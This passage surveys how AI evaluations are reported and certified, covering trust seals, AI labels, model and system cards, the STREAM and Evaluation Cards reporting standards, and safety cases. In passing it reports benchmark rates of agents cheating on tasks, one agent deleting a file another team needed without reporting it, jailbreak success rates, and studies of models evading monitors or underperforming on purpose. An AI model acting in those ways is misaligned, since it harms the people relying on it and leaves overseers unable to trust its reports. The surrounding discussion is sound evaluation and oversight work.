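TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) checked sites with and without the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spyware and spam. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, though most sites in both groups were sound. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

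His explanation is that a lax seal takes little effort to get and is most valuable to sites that visitors have reason to doubt. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter rules, gave visitors some useful information. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the better sellers apply for certification, but the model assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly. TRUSTe verified much less, so its seal attracted a different group. Part of the gap may also come from scope, since TRUSTe's seal was about privacy and SiteAdvisor also covered other harms. In 2014, the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, so some visitors saw a current seal that rested on an old review.

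The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows that a proper certificate can also fail. A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets European rules, and for higher-risk products an approved outside body must first assess it. The German company TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's breast implants by reviewing the design file and the quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP hid from the auditors that it was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

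Patients could reasonably take the mark to mean that somebody had checked the actual implants. TÜV Rheinland had never ordered tests on them or inspected PIP's business records. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that such bodies had no general duty to test devices, inspect business records or make unannounced visits unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French and German courts then disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. European law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. The certificate covered less than patients thought, even though there was a recognised body, a written standard and a court to decide on liability.

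Credit ratings show what happens when rules depend on an evaluator's opinion. Rating agencies have long described their grades as opinions about whether a borrower will repay, not as advice to buy. But in the 1930s US regulators began using ratings to restrict banks' investments, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote them into its capital rules for brokers. Under the standard method in the Basel II international banking rules of 2004, a bank that lent a company $100 million had to hold $1.6 million of capital against the loan if the company was rated AA−, and $4 million if it was rated A+, one step lower.

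The law professor Frank Partnoy has argued that rules like these give rating agencies a "regulatory license" to sell. Investors need the rating to satisfy the rule, so they keep using it even if they doubt its accuracy. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove their references to credit ratings, but replacing them was difficult because so many rules depended on them. An AI buyer who requires a certain leaderboard rank creates the same sort of demand on a small scale. The supplier then has to protect that rank, whether or not the test still measures what the buyer cares about.

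### METR's time horizon

METR has had to correct misreadings of its time horizon metric. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. People who saw this estimate on a chart often concluded that the model could work alone for five hours, or could do any job that takes a person five hours. In February 2026, *MIT Technology Review* called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI.

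METR has explained that both conclusions are wrong, since the figure doesn't measure how long a model runs and comes mostly from software tasks. In a 2025 comparison of several fields, METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were tens of times shorter. Readers can also easily overlook the 50% success rate. A manager who hands over a five-hour task because "the horizon is five hours" should expect failure about half the time, even if the task is just like METR's. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so giving the headline figure to the minute implied far more precision than METR claimed.

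The name probably adds to the problem. "Five hours" sounds like a specification, like a battery's life, whereas "34% of our tasks" makes people ask which tasks. Anyone who wanted an impressive headline for GPT-5.6 Sol could also have quoted only the highest of METR's three estimates, which counted cheating as success.

### A league table of hazards

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that invites comparison between models much more directly. Gray Swan describes it as "a public record of how frontier AI models behave on safety tests". It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, dates its measurements and publishes its methods, and it doesn't claim to certify anything.

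News reports quickly turned the results into a ranking of companies. In the test of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, accurately reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places, but the company names in the headline could mislead a buyer. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so the choice of model within one company can matter as much as the choice of company. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, appeared under the line "The end of reward hacking?", but 25 scenarios are too few to answer that question.

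Those 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The published rate is the average over the scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. For a company whose work resembles that one scenario, the relevant figure would be 20%. "Cheating" also has a broader meaning here than many readers would guess. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

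Readers need similar care with Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse. Its headline figure for chemical weapons is the chance that an attack gets past the model's safeguards "within one attempt", which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try again, and if every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the success rate per attempt can still be far lower than the share of attackers who eventually succeed. In one set of figures from Gray Swan's public attack competitions, 2.8% of attempts broke a model, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke one at least once.

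The amount of testing also differs between models. In early December, the tracker had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon. A reader who wants to know which model is "safer" would be comparing results on different sets of hazards. Gray Swan also provides press kits with charts, data and logo files. These make accurate reporting easier, but a marketing department would also want to copy a chart with a logo on it.

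### Disclaimers

Evaluators usually say what their results don't mean. When the British government set up UK AISI in 2023, it wrote that the institute's evaluations would not aim to call any AI system "safe", because the available methods might not justify that conclusion. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the team disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and that "these results do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", for instance in public use.

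A reader who missed that second disclaimer would make the opposite mistake and think the public versions were more dangerous than the test showed. The disclaimer is in the paper's abstract but not in the title of the institute's blog post, which says that the two models "solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". Many people will see only the title. A disclaimer protects the evaluator's reputation and informs people who read the original, but it can't do much for someone who sees the result in a headline or a sales presentation.

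### What AI labels do to trust

Researchers have tested how people react to AI labels, mostly with invented products. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, with ages and genders matched to the census. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same systems again as if the systems had received it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses. No comparison group rated the systems twice without a label, so some of the increase may reflect people guessing what the researchers expected.

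The researchers also interviewed 12 people. Some noted that the label didn't cover the AI's accuracy and warned that without accuracy figures it could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 thought that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, covered what they had expected. So the label could raise survey respondents' trust in a diagnostic system without telling them whether its diagnoses were right.

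De Almeida and colleagues ran three experiments with separate groups. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob. Those who saw a certification label rated their trust in its competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. This label raised trust in competence by 0.55 points more than the simple one, although it gave no results for MyJob on any of the principles.

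The third experiment tested whether a label on one AI system affects trust in another. Its 846 participants, a sample designed to represent the UK population, each rated two systems in turn. The first system had a label for half of the participants, and the second had no label for anyone.

| Average rating out of 7 | First system, with label | First system, without label | Second system, after a labelled one | Second system, after an unlabelled one |
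|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The drop in the second row for the unlabelled system could be due to chance, but the other two drops are statistically significant. The groups differed only in what they had seen before, so the second system lost some trust because its rival had a label. If certification is slow or expensive, small developers could lose customers this way without having failed any test. The label's effect was about the same for decisions on jobs and university places as for music and television recommendations, whereas Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect when more was at stake.

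A label with several levels might avoid this problem, because a missing label would no longer look like a fail. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, asked 100 German speakers to rate fictional smart fridges and voice assistants that had a red, yellow or green light, or no label. Trust and intention to use rose with each level, and people were willing to pay more for a better light. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. But in de Almeida and colleagues' experiment, participants read an explicit statement that the second system had not received a label, which probably made the missing label count against it.

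Pfeuffer told participants which seven criteria the lights summarised but deliberately gave no thresholds, and assigned the lights to products at random. Participants still treated green as worth paying for. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the lights, trusting green products more and red ones less. Pfeuffer advises caution about this result because some ratings were so low that they had little room to fall. Still, the result gives no reason to think that informed buyers will ignore a label whose standard they can't see.

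Labels have not worked in every study. *Bridging the Communication Gap*, by Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, notes that a 2024 study by Wischnewski and others found no such benefit from AI trust seals, and that research on seals for online shops has had mixed results. None of the experiments by Scharowski, de Almeida or Pfeuffer and their colleagues let people use a labelled system and see it fail. Pfeuffer cites earlier research suggesting that misplaced trust leads to disappointment and lower use in the long run, which would harm honest certifiers as well as users.

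### The case for labels

A strong argument for labels is that most people can't read an audit. Scharowski et al. and de Almeida et al. both point out that auditors write for regulators and other experts. A job applicant whose CV goes through an AI system has neither the access nor the training to check that system. Without a label, people still form judgements. Pfeuffer cites research showing that they rely on rough rules, such as trusting AI from universities more than AI from companies, and often assume that protections exist when they may not. A label backed by a real audit would be better than those guesses. The higher trust in these experiments would then be a benefit, because people would be relying on experts who had examined the system.

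The experiments can't show whether people would tell such a label from an empty one. Participants had only the researchers' description of what the labels were based on, and that was enough to change their ratings. Protection against empty labels therefore has to come from outside the label, through a published standard, repeat checks and someone with the power to withdraw the label.

A label can also show more of the result than a tick does. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 people, most of them working in technical jobs, prototype labels for two image-recognition models. Each label gave a letter grade, four measurements, the hardware and dataset, the month of issue and a code to scan for more information. The model that classified 63% of images correctly got an A, while the one that classified 81% correctly got a C, because the grade also counted speed and energy use, and the more accurate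 model used nearly three times as much power. A hospital that cared mainly about accuracy would want the model graded C, and its staff could see that from the measurements printed next to the grade, without reading an audit.

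## Model cards and standard forms for reporting evaluations

Printing the measurements next to a grade is a small version of an older idea, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for, how its makers tested it and how well it did. Researchers had recently found that commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers could not have learned this from the documentation.

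### The original model card

The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, the developer names the uses and users it had in mind and the uses to avoid. The sample card for a smile detector lists adding cartoon smiles to photos and describing pictures to blind people as intended uses. It lists judging emotions as a use to avoid, because the people who labelled the training photos went only by how faces looked.

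The "factors" are whatever might change performance, such as a person's age or skin type, the camera or the lighting. Developers report results for each factor and for combinations of factors, because looking at one factor at a time can hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired plenty of women and plenty of Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

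The same thing can happen with error rates. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of younger men, 18% of older men, 18% of younger women and 2% of older women. If the four groups are equally large, the error rate is 10% for men, women, the young and the old, so results reported by sex or age alone would show no difference between groups.

None of a model card's nine sections contains an overall grade. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing every type of error, because different errors matter to different people. The operator of a surveillance system worries most about missed matches, while the people under surveillance worry about false matches. Ideally, a digital card would have a slider so readers could move the decision threshold and see the error rates change. This is close to Jeffrey's view that scientists should supply the evidence and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

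Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for models that had already passed a careful review of whether their foreseeable benefits outweigh their foreseeable risks, so somebody still makes a judgement before the card appears. They admitted that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and that no standard format was likely to prevent misleading cards in the near future. They therefore recommended outside audits too.

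### The system cards of 2026

Developers of the most advanced models now publish much longer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. The two are the same model, with stricter safeguards in Fable and looser ones in Mythos.

| Chapter | Pages | Examples of its contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, outside testers |
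| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Biological weapons, automated AI research |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, self-harm, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, hidden instructions in web pages |
| Alignment | 49 | Deceiving users, cheating in training, evading monitors |
| Model welfare | 27 | Interviews with the model about its circumstances |
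| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, mathematics, office work, life sciences |

The card contains all three forms of result. It includes hundreds of scores. It also includes verdicts, such as Anthropic's judgement, held "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. In places, Anthropic also explains why a score doesn't support a verdict. For example, a version of the model without safeguards scored high enough on a test of running influence campaigns to suggest that it had reached a risk threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people.

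Results broken down by group were central to the 2018 proposal but now take up only a few pages, on bias and on performance in different languages. Part of the reason is that a general-purpose model, unlike a smile detector, has no short list of intended uses.

One advantage of a formal document is that its publisher can add a record of corrections. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a dated list of corrections, including some to charts that had named the wrong version of the model. Scores in advertisements rarely come with such a record.

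### STREAM and the five criteria on interpretation

A 200-page document can leave out what an expert needs to check a single test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how its designers built and scored it, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. For each criterion, a report earns one point for satisfying it fully, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise.

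The five criteria on interpretation deal with the step from score to verdict.

| What the developer reports | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | The judgement about the model's abilities and risk, and its effect on the developer's actions | How much each test and other source of evidence contributed |
| What would have changed them | Results that would have led to a different conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |
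| Forecast | How performance might improve over 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 if the weights will be public | Reasons, and a tentative date for reaching an important threshold |
| Time to think | Some statement of how long the safety team had with the results before release | A rough figure |
| Disagreement | Whether notable doubts or disputes arose | What they were and how the developer dealt with them |

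McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for each criterion. In the sample for the second criterion, an imaginary developer lists five findings, such as beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and commits to assigning a higher risk level if at least three occur. It sends the list to the British and American government testing bodies before it starts testing. Readers can see how close the model came to the higher level, and the developer can't quietly change the rule afterwards. In the sample for the fifth criterion, three of the eight members of a safety team dispute the risk level. A panel of outside experts supports the majority by two votes to one, and the company's leaders keep the level but bring forward the next test. A report that gave only the verdict "medium risk" would have left out this disagreement.

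The criterion on time matters because a team that gets its results two days before a launch has little chance to act on a bad result.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest description of a terrible test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. They consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion.

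By that standard, even the better reports of 2025 failed. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report included a sample question, full details of the elicitation, or a description of what results would have changed its conclusions. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

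The three companies had published before STREAM existed, so they weren't trying to meet it. All three graders had helped write the standard, though they invited the companies to dispute the marks.

In one of their cases, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that the easier format might be unable to distinguish the two models, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

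### OpenAI's reporting items

OpenAI published its guide to outside evaluations in May 2026, and it applies to tests of many kinds, including those of agents. It recommends that a report on an agent cover six items, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

- **The claim.** The evaluator states whether the test estimates what a model can do, compares models or checks safeguards.
- **The content.** Readers need enough detail about the tasks to know which skills or failures they test.
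- **The system tested.** This includes the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- **The budget.** The evaluator gives the limits on turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost of each success where that applies.
- **The elicitation.** The evaluator explains how they drew out the result and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
- **The validity checks.** The evaluator describes how they looked for cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance, awareness of the test and leaked answers, and what they did about the cases they found.

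The claim comes first because the right harness and budget depend on it, as the cyber tests showed. The validity checks need specifics rather than a general assurance. For example, if a model refused some tasks, OpenAI wants the report to give the number of samples affected.

OpenAI's list and STREAM complement each other. STREAM has no separate criterion for cheating or leaked answers, which were less of a problem for the question-and-answer tests it covers. OpenAI's list has no item for a human baseline, for disagreement among the evaluators or for what would have changed the conclusion. It also does not cover tests of misalignment, where OpenAI says the effect of the harness needs more research.

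### Evaluation Cards

STREAM and OpenAI's list both depend on somebody writing a better report, whereas *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses information that is already published. Its software collects test results, benchmark descriptions and facts about models from existing databases, matches different names for the same thing, and displays the combined record on a website.

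Each score is labelled at up to five levels. For example, somebody might claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH". The *family* is the group of related MATH benchmarks, and the *composite* is the collection that included the test, in this case one by the company Artificial Analysis. The *benchmark* is a set of questions called MATH-500, the *split* is its advanced mathematics section, and the *metric* is accuracy. The 0.994 therefore comes from one section of one version of the test. Another organisation's "MATH" score may differ at some of these levels, in which case a reader would learn little about the models by comparing the two scores.

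The website adds four signals to the scores, showing whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Reuel and colleagues decided against letter grades, pass marks and rankings by completeness.

The choice of signals was based partly on interviews with 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy interviewees wanted enough information to repeat a test. All the policy interviewees wanted to know whether a result came from the developer or from an outsider. They also wanted clear conclusions, since they had little time to piece together technical details. Several technical interviewees wanted more information about how the scoring worked.

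The website therefore has two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings by name, such as "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. The summary view, which is the default, replaces this with "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also has short notes on what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Interviewees generally liked the tool, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. But the researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and were asking about their own product. They have not yet systematically tested whether people understand it.

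### What the audit found

In June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The researchers grouped these results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, they looked for only two settings, temperature and maximum answer length. For agent tests, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits, which were missing every time.

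The database had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries for these contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 17% of them on average.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second result to check against it. That party is often an outsider rather than the model's developer. Outsiders supplied 87% of the results for GPT-5, for example. Several organisations' scores could be compared on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. GPT-5's score on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

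That threshold is the same for every test and doesn't account for chance. If two evaluators each drew 100 tasks from a pool on which a model's true success rate was 34%, their scores would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time by chance alone. Scores should vary less when both evaluators use the same fixed questions.

The audit measures only what has reached the database, so a temperature setting published in a PDF could count as missing if nobody entered it. The researchers also report that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card for the software to read. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The low median therefore mostly reflects the missing cards. The finding on settings is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator who reports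 a score could enter two more numbers in a few seconds.

### Who fills in cards, and who reads them

An earlier study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in 32,111 ordinary model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often neglected those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact, although a cautious user needs the first two most.

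The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were sparse or missing, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. Some people apparently notice whether a model has a good card, but a download doesn't show that they read about the model's limits or changed their plans because of them.

There is even less evidence about the long system cards. A blogger who reviews the card for each new leading model admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* to skipping parts of that 319-page card. If a dedicated reader skips parts, few buyers will read the whole document. Many will instead see a product page like Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which has a table of scores and refers readers to the system card for the methods.

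### Criticisms of cards, and the replies

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) criticise model cards because developers write the cards for their own models and because the cards focus more on technical performance than on effects on people. They propose an independent label, like the nutrition label on food, with links from each summary score to the conversations behind it. Most of the tests in Anthropic's September card were the company's own, though it also used outside testers such as METR.

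Automatic extraction helps by showing who reported each result and placing any outside results next to it, but it can't check a test that only the developer has run. STREAM offers a partial solution for details too sensitive to publish. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Developers could do the same for tests that outsiders can't repeat.

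**Developers can leave things out.** A standard form makes some omissions visible, because readers notice a blank next to "human baseline" more easily than a missing paragraph. But the form has no blank for a test that the developer never mentions. Readers could spot the missing test if developers registered their plans before testing. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field is empty for every benchmark in the database.

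Putting a short summary on top of the full document is a good answer to the complaint that these documents are too long, provided that readers can get from the summary to the evidence. Anthropic's September card opens with a four-page summary. OpenAI published *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a numbered list of main points, alongside that model's system card. Whoever writes the summary still decides what most people will learn, and a developer has reasons to put the good news there. The summary view in Evaluation Cards leaves less room for this because it has the same fields for every benchmark.

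**Forms encourage box-ticking.** McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by making their questions specific. For instance, they ask about the question writers' experience and whether anybody independently reviewed the answer key, rather than asking for a general description of how a test was developed. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a complete record as proof of a good evaluation, which is one reason they give no grades. Yet their website shows completeness as a number from 0 to 1, and anyone can turn such numbers into a ranking. They acknowledge that they can't fully prevent people from misreading completeness as quality.

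Long forms also take time to fill in, and evaluators have often ignored them. Evaluation Cards therefore accepts partial records, and STREAM comes with a three-page template, since its authors found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Allowing blanks lets a developer skip an awkward question, but that seems acceptable as long as the blank remains visible, because a form that nobody fills in gives readers no information.

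### A card for the troubleshooting test

A short card for the model that solved 34 of 100 laboratory tasks might combine OpenAI's items with STREAM's criteria on interpretation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The model solved 34 of 100 tasks. At 40, our policy requires stronger safeguards. The test may understate the model's ability. |
| Claim tested | Capability: the model solves fewer than 40% of laboratory troubleshooting tasks of this kind. |
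| Who ran the test | The developer |
| Model version, harness and tools | *Not stated* |
| Budget | Success was still rising at the largest setting tried. *Size of that setting not stated.* |
| Result | 34%, with an approximate 95% interval of 25% to 43% |
| Refusals | 12, counted as failures. The model solved 34 of the 88 tasks it attempted (39%). |
| Checks for cheating and leaked answers | *Not stated* |
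| Human baseline | *Not stated* |
| Link to real misuse | We assume that the tasks resemble the problems a misuser would face. We did not test this. |
| What would have changed the conclusion | A score of 40 or more. Solving half of the refused tasks would have been enough. |
| Forecast | *Not stated* |
| Time between result and release | *Not stated* |
| Disagreements | *Not stated* |
| Other tests run but not reported here | *Not stated* |

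The top line is short enough for a journalist or a busy executive, and it includes the main doubt along with the score. The safeguards team can go straight to the refusals. A buyer will notice that the card has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the model would do this work better than the buyer's own staff.

The earlier three-claim write-up contained nearly all the same findings, but readers could not see what was missing. On this card, eight entries are wholly or partly blank. A regulator could ask the developer about these entries without knowing anything about laboratory work, and "other tests run but not reported here" would be a good place to start.

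## Safety cases and risk reports

The card for the troubleshooting test gives the facts about the test, but not the reasoning connecting those facts to a decision to release the model. A safety case sets out that reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk there.

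A safety case therefore still ends in a verdict, but it also gives the supporting argument, so a reader who disagrees with the verdict can say which part of the argument they reject.

### The parts of a safety case

The writer of a safety case first decides what it covers. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system, then state the conditions it will operate in. If the boundary is too small, the case leaves out some risks that the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things they can't control. For an AI model, the writer has to decide whether the case covers only the model or also the filters and account checks around it. Long adds that engineers usually concentrate on intended use, but the writer of a case about weapons has to assume that somebody will deliberately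 misuse the model.

The writer next states the top claim, which is the verdict the decision-maker needs. The writer splits it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps splitting until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result, or on an assumption stated without proof. Engineers often draw the result as a tree.

A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. It might count directly against a claim, such as a second test on which the model did well. It might discredit the evidence, for example by showing that the scorer marked good answers as wrong. Or it might show that sound evidence has little to do with the claim, because the tasks look nothing like the work a misuser would need to do.

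### A claim tree for the troubleshooting test

Suppose the developer wants to argue from its 34 solved tasks that the model does not materially help a novice to do dangerous laboratory work. The tree might look like this:

- Top claim: this model does not materially help a novice to do dangerous laboratory work.
  - A. The 100 tasks resemble the help that such a novice would need. *Assumption, untested.*
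  - B. The model can solve fewer than 40% of tasks like these.
    - B1. It solved 34 of 100. *Evidence: the log of the run. Defeater: the interval reaches 43%.*
    - B2. The test drew out the model's full ability. *Defeaters: the model refused 12 tasks, and success was still rising at the largest budget.*
    - B3. No cheating, leaked answers or marking errors distorted the score. *No evidence given.*
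  - C. A model that solves fewer than 40% of the tasks gives a novice no material help. *Support: the developer's policy. Defeater: there is no human baseline.*

Branch B2 fails because the developer's own results count against it. B depends on B2, and the top claim depends on B, so the argument fails too. The top claim could still be true, but the developer hasn't given a good reason to believe it. A and C are weak because nobody has tested them.

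The tree also helps the developer decide what to do next. Repairing B2 takes fairly little work. The developer could rerun the test with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and raise the budget until success levels off. But more work on B would not make up for a false A, and testing A might take a trial with real novices.

The developer could also argue that the model's safeguards would keep a novice from using the ability, rather than that the model lacks it. That argument needs its own evidence, for instance that filters run on every conversation and catch the relevant requests, and that jailbreaks rarely work. The 12 refusals would support this argument, but only weakly, since the model attempted the other 88 tasks.

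### From nuclear plants and oil rigs to AI

British regulators developed safety cases for industries where a fixed list of rules could not cover every plant. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Britain began to license nuclear sites and required operators to justify the safety of their plants to an inspectorate. On North Sea oil platforms, inspectors still checked equipment against detailed rules when Piper Alpha exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that each operator write a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform. The government made this a legal requirement in 1992 and extended it to the railways in 1994 as it privatised them.

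Under this approach, the operator carries the burden of proof because it knows the plant best, and the regulator's job is to challenge the operator's argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) therefore calls safety cases "defensible" as well as structured.

Joshua Clymer and three co-authors applied the idea to advanced AI in March 2024, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They described four arguments a developer might make: that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. They expected developers to need the later arguments as models improved.

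That November, UK AISI published a template for the first of these arguments, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) applied it to cyberattacks. A developer starts from the claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides that claim by who might attack, what they might target and how. For each attack, the developer chooses proxy tasks and uses test results to show that the model can't do them. The troubleshooting tree has the same structure. The template suited models that failed such tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, has since solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range. A safety case for a model like that has to depend much more on its safeguards.

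OpenAI moved the idea to an earlier stage of development. Its chief executive said in September that the company now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. Two weeks later, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) continues. OpenAI hopes that these documents will one day amount to safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before.

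OpenAI's guidelines require someone outside the group that wrote the safety case to look for flaws in it and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors need enough access to check the case's contents, and the company must have a plan to pause the relevant training if a new discovery could invalidate the case. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

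### What Anthropic's Risk Reports must contain

Anthropic's Risk Reports serve much of the purpose of a safety case, but each one covers several models and threats, and Anthropic publishes them on a schedule rather than with each release. An earlier trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published its first full Risk Report in February 2026.

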